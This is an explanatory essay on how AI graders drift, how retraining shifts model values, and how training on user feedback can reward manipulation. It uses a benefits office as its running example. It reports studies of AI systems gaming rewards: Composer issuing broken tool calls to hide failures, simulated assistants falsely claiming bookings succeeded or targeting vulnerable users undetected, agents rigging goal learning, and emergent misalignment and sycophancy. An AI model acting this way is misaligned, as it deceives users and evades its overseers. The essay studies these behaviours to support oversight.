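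There is less evidence on how well a fixed grader keeps agreeing with people. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that uses an AI grader to check explanations of its recommendations before customers see them. Each week, people label about 300 of the explanations, with newer items deliberately overrepresented. Throughout a large online trial, the grader's agreement with people stayed within the range of people's agreement with each other.

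This is encouraging, but a declining grader could still pass, because the acceptable range widens when people disagree more about a difficult sample. The weekly reviews also revealed recurring faults that didn't show up in the agreement scores because the written criteria didn't mention them. A benefits office might have the same problem if its grader and reviewers both followed a checklist that didn't include whether the letter gave an address for appeals.

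### Finding out whether the grader changed

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested a way to monitor a system and its AI grader together. The developer sets aside "anchors", old outputs with fixed human labels, and has the current grader rescore one of them at regular intervals. A change in the system can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels changes, the grader has changed. If scores fall only on new outputs, the system or the mix of requests is the more likely cause.

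Li tested the method on two real changes of grader. It detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system. In a harder test, a stricter prompt lowered the scores of current outputs enough to trigger the alarm for a worse system. The method still attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. When Li repeated that test on summaries, where the stricter prompt shifted scores more, the method identified the grader as the cause in all 240 runs.

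The rule is designed to attribute the change to the grader when both alarms go off close together, because the grader's scores are no longer reliable. A developer could therefore miss a real decline in the system that happened at the same time. Before dismissing the alarm about the system, the developer should rescore recent outputs with the old grader, if it is still available.

Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. A common test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If the benefits office runs it on independent data every month for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. In Li's experiment, repeating such a test after every new observation produced false alarms in 75% of the streams where nothing had changed.

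Li instead uses a running bet against the claim that the grader is unchanged. The stake starts at 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by a factor that averages 1 if the grader is unchanged. In that case, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks it. With three criteria, each of which could become stricter or more lenient, the developer runs six bets and raises the threshold to 6 × 20 = 120.

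Checking the grader against the anchors compares it with the judgements people made on the day they labelled them. People may no longer agree with those labels. In the study by Shankar and colleagues, some participants went back to change earlier grades while they were still working. The office therefore also needs people to relabel some of the anchors, because otherwise the grader can pass every check while claimants and reviewers move to a different standard. If the new labels differ from the old ones and the grader's scores haven't changed, the reviewers' standard has changed.

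## How far does repeated retraining move the system's values?

Few studies have followed real human labels through many rounds of retraining. Anthropic's weekly cycle in 2022 lasted about five weeks and collected only helpfulness labels, while Wolf and colleagues used a fixed model in place of human reviewers. The most detailed measurements of expressed values come from two experiments that followed models through two or three stages of training, but neither experiment had people label the model's own outputs between stages. These experiments show how each kind of training can change a model's values, but not where a year of monthly retraining would leave the benefits office's assistant.

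### When small changes add up

Each round of training multiplies the reference model's odds of producing one output rather than another, so the effect of repeated rounds depends on which system the office uses as the reference.

Suppose reviewers split 60–40 between two letters every month, β is 1, and the assistant initially writes each letter half the time. If the office retrains from the original assistant each month, the new version writes the majority's letter 60% of the time, however many rounds it runs. If the office instead retrains from the previous month's assistant, each round multiplies the odds of writing the majority's letter by 1.5. That letter's share rises to 77% after three rounds and 98% after ten, although the reviewers still split 60–40.

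A large β limits how far one round can move the assistant, but it doesn't limit the total over many rounds. Real training runs usually stop short of the exact solution, so the assistant would probably move more slowly.

### How much one stage moves a model's stances

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's positions repeatedly during training. The 550 test questions came from the PRISM dataset, with 50 on each of eleven topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At each saved checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Averaging these probabilities over a topic's questions gives three numbers that add up to 1.

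The researchers defined drift magnitude as the change in one of the three numbers between the start and end of a training stage. They defined drift time as the fraction of the stage that passes before that number comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point. GPT-4o's classifications seem reliable enough for this purpose. Two of the researchers checked 100 of them and agreed with 92%, and a second AI model gave the same label in about 93% of 25,000 cases.

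They started with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, which had learned to continue text but not to act as assistants. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with an AI assistant, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers that a language model wrote. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's answers by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supporting share by 0.15.

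The models had largely copied the stances in their data. Of the WildChat examples related to the eleven topics, 72% were neutral, and in a sample of those, 62% were refusals or similar responses. In Alpaca, 67% of the related examples supported the topic. Neither dataset was meant to teach political positions. WildChat is a collection of logged outputs, so if an office fine-tunes a new assistant on the old one's approved letters, the new assistant may also pick up positions that no reviewer considered when approving the letters.

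The second stage was preference training on two public sets of comparisons, one of them from Anthropic's 2022 project. The researchers tried PPO, DPO and SIMPO. SIMPO trains directly on comparisons, as DPO does, but has no reference model and largely stops adjusting once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting change in values as "minimal to no value drift". Their own figures for the other set of comparisons, UltraFeedback, are less uniform. This is how much the supporting share changed:

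| Topic | PPO | DPO | SIMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A rise of 0.27 is too large to call "minimal", since it exceeds the 0.15 that Alpaca added to support for immigration. DPO's numbers were small, but it still shifted about 0.10 from neutral to opposed on immigration and climate action. Preference training moved stances less than fine-tuning on WildChat did, but a developer couldn't assume that it left them unchanged.

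The researchers attribute the smaller effect to the comparison pairs, most of which contained preferred and rejected answers that took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or style. To test this, they had a language model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 requests, then marked either all the supporting or all the opposing answers as preferred. With this data, DPO raised support for abortion by 0.84 or opposition to it by 0.90, depending on which side they marked as preferred. These figures are for the smallest Llama model after fine-tuning on WildChat.

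PPO barely changed that model's stance on abortion in either direction, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the values learned in fine-tuning. Their results for models that began with Alpaca don't support this. When opposing answers were preferred, PPO raised opposition by between 0.16 and 0.54 across the eleven topics. The paper reports these same changes for both a Llama and a Qwen model, so at least one set is presumably a mistake, but PPO evidently changed one of the models substantially.

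For the benefits office, how the two responses in each comparison differ may matter more than the number of comparisons. If reviewers keep choosing between two refusals that differ only in politeness, training will mostly change the assistant's politeness. Training could change who gets the supplement if reviewers instead choose between refusing a claim and granting it.

### Majorities in the training data

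Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied how many training examples came from each side of a disagreement. They used US opinion surveys to compare Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high-school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each pair, they kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left between 104 and 200 questions per pair.

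The researchers used half of the questions for training (the covered questions), each reworded 25 times, and held back the rest (the uncovered questions). They built eleven training sets, in which the share p of examples giving the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

Every model began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some then went through DPO, GRPO or both, in either order, which makes five training paths. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question (eight here), and training makes those that score above their average more likely. The researchers drew one group's answer at random, with probability p of drawing the first group's, and gave the model's answers a high score if they matched it. They used balanced data for every stage except the last, so the results mainly reflect the effect of the last stage.

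The agreement score counts the questions on which the model gives each group's most common answer:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

An agreement score of 0.5 means the model sides with each group equally often. The amplification score measures how much further the model leans toward the majority group than its data does. If p is the share of examples from group 1, amplification is agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5. For example, if 70% of the examples come from group 1 and the agreement score is 0.85, amplification is 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

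These are the averages of their published scores over three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and the three pairs of groups, in percentage points:

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | +15 | −5 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17 | −7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +9 | −8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4 | −10 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +13 | −9 |

The training sets behind these averages were typically 25 points from an even split, and the models trained with SFT alone ended about 40 points from it. On covered questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, groups and path showed amplification. The exception was a Qwen model trained on the education questions with DPO last, which scored −5.7.

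Part of the effect arises because the researchers counted only each model's most likely answer. A model that has learned a 70–30 split perfectly gives the majority's answer a probability of 70%, so under this scoring it sides with the majority every time. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on every path, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. The original scoring is still relevant to an assistant that decides claims, since an office would probably want the assistant's most likely decision every time.

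The training also affected the models' answers to questions it had not included. These answers leaned the same way as the training data but less strongly, and the lean stopped growing once the majority in the data passed about 70%.

Having the models write out their reasoning before answering brought agreement close to the proportions in the data. But the models still learned the leaning, which grew with the majority. In SFT and DPO, they also learned from reasoning that another AI model had written to justify an answer it was given, so the result may not apply to an assistant that reasons through a case itself.

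These are survey answers, not judgements of an assistant's conduct, and the groups often had similar views overall even where their most common answers differed. But the results suggest that when an office's reviewers are divided on a question, training may not reproduce that division.

### Correcting last year's labels with this year's

Suppose last year's reviewers favoured curt refusal letters and the assistant learned to write them. This year's reviewers are split evenly between curt and friendly letters, and the office expects another round of training to bring the assistant back to the middle.

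In a similar experiment, Liu and colleagues used SFT to give eleven copies of a Llama model different leanings, from almost never agreeing with Democrats over Republicans to almost always doing so. They then retrained each copy on each of the eleven mixtures of data from the two sides. With SFT, the mixture that made a copy evenly balanced always had between 40% and 60% of its data from each side, whatever the copy's earlier leaning. With DPO, balanced data left the copies close to their earlier leanings, and the strongly one-sided copies needed a clear majority of data from the other side to become balanced.

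The training formulas explain most of the difference between SFT and DPO. SFT teaches the model to reproduce the proportions in its latest data, so with enough training the model's starting point no longer affects the result. DPO starts by giving each option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, so evenly split labels leave the model unchanged.

If the reference model gives the curt letter 99% of the time, the share of comparisons that must favour the friendly letter before the two come out equal is

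share = 99^β / (1 + 99^β)

The required majority is 61% with β = 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used, and 91% with β = 0.5. In practice, the office might need an even larger majority.

GRPO learns only from differences in score among the eight answers the model writes to each question, so it learns nothing from a question if all eight score the same. If the model writes a friendly letter 1% of the time, the chance of at least one in eight attempts is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, so GRPO would learn nothing about friendliness from most requests.

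When the researchers applied SFT, DPO and then GRPO, 4 of the 11 Llama copies, 5 Qwen copies and 8 OLMo copies never reached an even balance with any final mixture. With GRPO before DPO, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0, so neither order was reliably better. The first two stages both used the lopsided data, which may have made the leaning harder to remove.

The office should check whether new labels have removed an old habit, even when the labels are sound. If this year's reviewers strongly prefer friendly letters, DPO can move the assistant towards them. A habit that reviewers no longer favour but don't penalise could survive many rounds. SFT would remove it more predictably, although it also produced some of the strongest amplification in the experiment. The office could also return to a version of the assistant from before the habit developed.

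A correction may be easier to undo than the original leaning. Liu and colleagues trained models further on the opposing group's answers and measured how often they switched sides. Among models with three training stages, those whose leaning had reversed switched on 62–83% of the questions on which they had sided with their preferred group, compared with 25–28% for those that had kept the same leaning throughout. With two stages, the gap was smaller, at 35–37% compared with 20–26%. Two assistants with the same score can therefore respond differently to later labels.

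### Mixing labels from two periods

If labelers become stricter by the same amount on every output, that doesn't change what the assistant learns from one period's labels, but it can change what the assistant learns when the office pools those labels with older ones.

Suppose the assistant used to write formal letters and now writes plain ones that are equally good. Last year's reviewers accepted 80% of the formal letters. This year's reviewers are stricter and accept 70% of the plain ones. The difference in log-odds is

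ln(80/20) − ln(70/30) = 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54

A reward model trained on both years' labels will treat this as a difference in quality. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a formal letter by exp(0.54 / 0.5), or about 3. An assistant that had been writing the two styles equally often would then write formal letters 75% of the time, even though no reviewer prefers them. With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds by about 200.

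This happens only if the reward model can distinguish the two years' letters. If the letters look the same, it will score them all according to the combined acceptance rate of about 75%, and the bias disappears. But a new greeting or a changed paragraph order could be enough to identify the year, and each retraining tends to introduce such differences.

Pooling the labels can also hide real progress. Suppose the plain letters are better by 0.54 in log-odds and the reviewers have become stricter by the same amount. The reviewers now accept 80% of the plain letters, the same share they used to accept of the formal ones, so the reward model doesn't learn to score the better style higher. On Chatbot Arena, better models and stricter voters nearly cancelled out in the same way.

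If the office has relabelled some old letters, it can correct for a general change in strictness. It adds a term for each period when it fits the reward model:

log-odds of acceptance = reward of the output + adjustment for the period

The office uses the relabelled letters to estimate this year's adjustment, which is −0.54 relative to last year's. It then trains the assistant on the reward alone, which is 1.39 for both styles. Without relabelled letters, the adjustment might remove a real decline in quality.

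Comparisons avoid much of the problem because a reviewer's general strictness cancels out. The office could also discard last year's labels, but it would lose the benefit Wolf and colleagues found in having more data.

Adjusting for the period can't correct for a new rule, such as the telephone rule that cut acceptance of refusals sent without a call from 90% to 10%. With equal numbers of labels from each year, the pooled acceptance rate is 50% and the reward is 0, but it should be −2.20 under the current rule. Fine-tuning on approved letters would be worse, because nine in ten of the approved refusals without a call would date from before the rule. The office has to relabel those older letters or leave them out.

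The figures in these examples are invented. In a real system, the size of the effect will depend on how easily the reward model can recognise older outputs.

### Effects outside the subject of the labels

Retraining on one subject can change how a model behaves on others. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets (sentence puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics), then trained smaller models on the answers. The training data contained no opinion questions, and a reviewer would have had no obvious reason to object to the answers, but the smaller models still took on some of the original models' leanings.

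In a more alarming case, reported in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then sometimes said, in response to questions unrelated to code, that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. This effect, in which training on a narrow task worsens a model's conduct across unrelated subjects, is usually called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), it largely disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. That suggests the model learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

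The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, so the 6% figure is the better guide to how often the model gives misaligned answers.

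Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but often failed to find it in other models. They trained each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, and measured the effect as the difference between the two versions. In GPT-4o, insecure code worsened results by 23.1 percentage points on a deception test and by 13.4 points on their own set of 240 prompts. They then ran the comparison twice on each of 12 open models, with different random seeds. Only two models showed a significant effect both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it once.

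The affected models had usually learned most of the coding task before their answers to other questions became worse. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. An AI judge scored the answers and agreed only moderately with a second judge, so small differences are uncertain. Even so, a developer could reasonably save several versions during training and test each on unrelated questions, instead of testing only the last one.

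*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether good data repairs the damage done by bad data, training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to restore the model's good behaviour, and later risky examples no longer spoiled it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could make the repaired model misbehave again. They used one model and mainly one dataset, so the result doesn't show that repairs generally fail, but it does show that a difference in length can make a repair look more durable than it is.

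The damage may also be hard to spot with a short test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that it varied widely between questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes earlier evidence that the form of misalignment depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control or violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice gave harmful recommendations. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment.

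The training data in these experiments was deliberately harmful and usually made up the whole training set. A benefits office whose reviewers mistakenly approve some letters with the wrong appeal period has a much milder problem, and nothing here shows that its assistant would start threatening people. But the office could miss a smaller loss of honesty if it tested only benefits letters. To check, it can train a second copy on the same letters with the errors corrected and ask both copies questions about unrelated subjects. If only the copy trained on the uncorrected letters becomes less truthful, the errors are the likely cause.

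## What happens when the system influences the people who judge it?

A paid reviewer at the benefits office reads a letter that the assistant wrote to somebody else. Suppose the office also puts thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every letter and retrains the assistant on claimants' votes. The woman with the missing payslip now judges a letter that affects her. If the assistant tells her kindly that such refusals are routine and that hardly anyone appeals, she may give the letter a thumbs up because it has lowered her expectations.

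Paid reviewers can also favour answers that agree with them, but a system usually knows nothing about the reviewer who will judge a particular answer. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the system can therefore learn only the tricks that work on reviewers in general. Users, however, often reveal their fears, beliefs and plans before they vote, so training on their votes can reward a system for treating people differently according to their weaknesses.

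Training on users' votes can reward answers that exploit people's existing tastes or answers that change what people believe, feel or expect. The evidence from real products mostly concerns existing tastes, while the evidence that training rewards changing people comes from simulations and theory. None of this evidence involves ethical labels on logged decisions.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

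The update combined several changes, including new ways to use user feedback, memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the votes probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

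OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for it. The company released the update because users seemed to like it, and later called that the wrong decision. On the night of Sunday 27 April, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

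OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things. The new version had been trained partly on such votes, so its good result in those tests was weak evidence against the testers' concerns.

OpenAI named the votes as one of several causes, and neither of its accounts reports a comparison in which only the votes changed. The shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is plausible, but OpenAI published no measurements of how users changed.

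### Training on heart reactions

A study at Meta isolates the effect of a user signal much better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether someone would react to a message from the company's chatbot with a heart, which happened to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on this prediction. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions and recorded their reactions to at least a million prompts for each:

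| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in heart reactions was from about 0.10% of messages to 0.128%. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 1% to 19%. Even that range may be too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent although one person may have sent many.

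People often gave a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye, sometimes repeatedly and for no reason, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Its tone also became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in emotional conversations, such as role-play and relationship support.

The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract those low scores. A benefits office that trained on similar reactions might get warmer letters that are no more truthful. The experiment counted reactions to messages, so it can't show whether the cheerful versions changed what users believed or expected.

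### Avoiding a bad rating

A system can also improve its ratings by avoiding cases where it would be rated badly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent Composer on signals from users as they work. Cursor collects responses to the current version, calculates new weights, runs its tests and can release an update about every five hours. In the company's own A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error, and these signals concern code rather than ethics.

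Cursor's Composer model learned two ways to avoid bad ratings. Cursor had been discarding examples with an invalid tool call (a malformed instruction to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to produce a broken call when it was likely to fail at the task, which kept the failure from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as bad examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Staff noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

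Jackson and colleagues argue that users with work to do are harder to cheat than a simulated test, and that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward truly captures what users want. But both tricks worked because the reward didn't meet that condition. Programmers can also usually run the code to see if it works, whereas a claimant who waits thirty days before appealing may never find out that the wait was unnecessary.

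Sometimes developers want a system to hold back. Cursor's older Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of its reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

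so the model should stay silent unless p is above 25%. With a cycle of one and a half to two hours, Cursor produced a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, users who worked the same amount would accept only about 1% more suggestions in total. That may be a real improvement, because unwanted suggestions are distracting. At the benefits office, though, an assistant that stayed silent whenever it expected a thumbs down would abandon the claimants with the hardest cases, and its average rating would rise.

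### Targeting the people who reward it

Williams and colleagues tested what happens when some users reward harmful answers. They repeatedly retrained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users simulated by other language models. The model had already been through safety training and behaved well in most of the tests at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of retraining.

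In one test, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In another test, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The assistant learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. This second test is the clearest example of training that rewards an assistant for changing the rater, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic.

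They also varied the share of users who would reward the assistant for encouraging harmful behaviour in therapy-like conversations. Even when only 2% would, the assistant learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when these users weren't described as gullible.

The benefits office would have trouble noticing such behaviour. If 2% of claimants received manipulative letters, a monthly sample of 500 would include about ten of them. Even if reviewers rejected all ten, the score would move by at most 2 points, which is less than its usual margin of error. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem either. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the model's results on these tests were no different from before.

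Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up to three-quarters of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it flagged as harmful before each round of training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking test, however, the filter stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned a subtler tactic instead, discouraging people from booking at all.

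The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and used no real users, so their results don't show how often this happens in practice. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained, which also makes it more credible that real raters would reward some deception.

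Some users may steer a model deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with 7-billion-parameter models and simulated feedback logs in which a single user's votes could change what a model told everyone. Limiting how much any one account can contribute to training, as OpenAI did with requests for InstructGPT, would reduce that influence but would not stop a coordinated group.

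### Retraining can settle in a bad place

Suppose that, before they use the assistant, claimants want reassurance in 30% of their letters. For every 10 percentage points of reassurance they receive, they come to want 5 points more. Each month the office retrains the assistant to supply whatever share claimants currently want:

next month's share = 0.3 + 0.5 × this month's share

The share rises from zero to 30%, then 45%, 52.5% and 56.25%, and approaches 60%, where it would stay because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

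*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its use would produce the same model.

They prove that repeated retraining reaches a single stable point if

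ε < γ / β

ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. The loss is the penalty for prediction errors that training minimises. γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves as the model changes, and β is an upper limit on how quickly its slope changes when the model or the data change. For squared error both equal 2, so retraining settles if ε is below 1. In the reassurance example ε is 0.5, so each round halves the remaining distance to 60%. If claimants instead wanted 12 points more for every extra 10 they received, the share would keep rising until every letter was reassuring.

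Retraining can also alternate between two predictions forever. Perdomo and colleagues describe a model that predicts a number between 0 and 1, where the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least a half and 1 otherwise. Each retrained model predicts the last outcome, which causes the opposite one.

The proof doesn't apply directly to a language model, because a neural network's loss generally doesn't curve upwards everywhere in this way. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that retraining isn't guaranteed to settle if any of the conditions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can still settle without that condition on the loss, given a different assumption about how the data respond to the model. The original framework also assumes that releasing the same model at different times produces the same data. But people remember what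 they have seen, and voters on Chatbot Arena became stricter even about models that hadn't changed.

When the process settles, it means only that the office has stopped finding reasons to change the assistant. Claimants get the 60% reassurance they now want, but they wanted 30% before the assistant influenced them, and the reassurance may be false.

A stable model may not even be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the prediction. In one version, a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the true probability becomes 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.25θ. (Half the time the same numbers apply to tails.) These two models give different results:

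| | θ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 0.267 | 77% | 77% | 0.179 |
| Model with the lowest error | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The model with the lowest error overstates the chance of heads, which makes heads more likely and the coin easier to predict. Likewise, a forecast of a claimant's satisfaction could be accurate because the assistant has made claimants predictable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) includes a more extreme result, that a model's predictions can match the outcomes they cause even when its average loss is as high as possible.

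### When a system can steer what it learns

In the reassurance example, nobody is trying to influence claimants. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that plans ahead while it is still learning what to aim for. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. The child gets 10 points for succeeding as a banker if the answer was banking, but only 1 for succeeding as a doctor if the answer was medicine. The child wants as many points as possible and knows how likely each parent is to give each answer.

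| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Both would give the same answer | Reveals the answer but can't change it | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Can change the answer, but not in a predictable direction | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

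In the last case, the child asks the mother and so chooses a goal instead of learning one. The child would ask her even if doing so lost the child a point under either career, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1. That point would be wasted by the standards of both careers.

An agent may also avoid learning which goal people want it to pursue. Armstrong and colleagues tested an agent in a small simulated world where it could collect money, the banker's goal, or a stethoscope, the doctor's. It could ask its parents which to pursue, and both would have said "doctor". The agent learned not to ask, remained undecided between the goals, and took the money. This scored 4.9 points by the agent's own measure but −0.1 by the parents' standard.

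Composer's broken tool calls similarly kept unwelcome feedback out of training, although Composer probably learned to make them by trial and error. If the benefits assistant could decide when to show the voting buttons, training could teach it to show them only to claimants whose claims it had granted.

Unriggable learning isn't always safe either. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player that will learn from a fair coin toss whether its goal is for white or black to win. The same toss assigns it that side, so it would normally try to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals but not the sides, so that its goal is for its opponent to win. Each goal is still equally likely, but the player benefits from the swap because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

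Armstrong and colleagues propose judging an agent by the feedback people would have given if the agent had followed a fixed default behaviour or had never been switched on. The agent can still influence people, but it can't change that hypothetical feedback. The office would have to estimate the feedback, perhaps from claimants who haven't used the assistant. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify as it runs can almost certainly be rigged. A developer who wants to be able to correct the system every month therefore can't also have a full guarantee against steering.

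### Which preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask how to judge a system that changes what people want. In their main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, three rounds of conspiracy theories have these totals:

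| Whose judgement counts | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 | +300 |

Judging the system by Bob's final preferences gives it the most freedom to manipulate him, since one round is enough to make him approve. Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF resembles this rule, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. Judging each moment by the preferences Bob has at the time, as recommender systems that maximise clicks do, makes changing his preferences worthwhile from the third round.

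Using his original preferences protects Bob only if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts out as a believer, then by that standard the system should keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Serving someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man who wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

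One approach, close to Armstrong and colleagues' proposal, is to judge the system by the preferences people would have developed without it. This allows for natural changes of mind, but those preferences can be mistaken too, and the poet's ambition would still lead the system to push him. It also gives the system no credit for improving on those preferences, though a therapy chatbot or a tutor is useful partly because it changes people. A stricter rule would forbid any influence on preferences, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples that leaves doing nothing as the only option.

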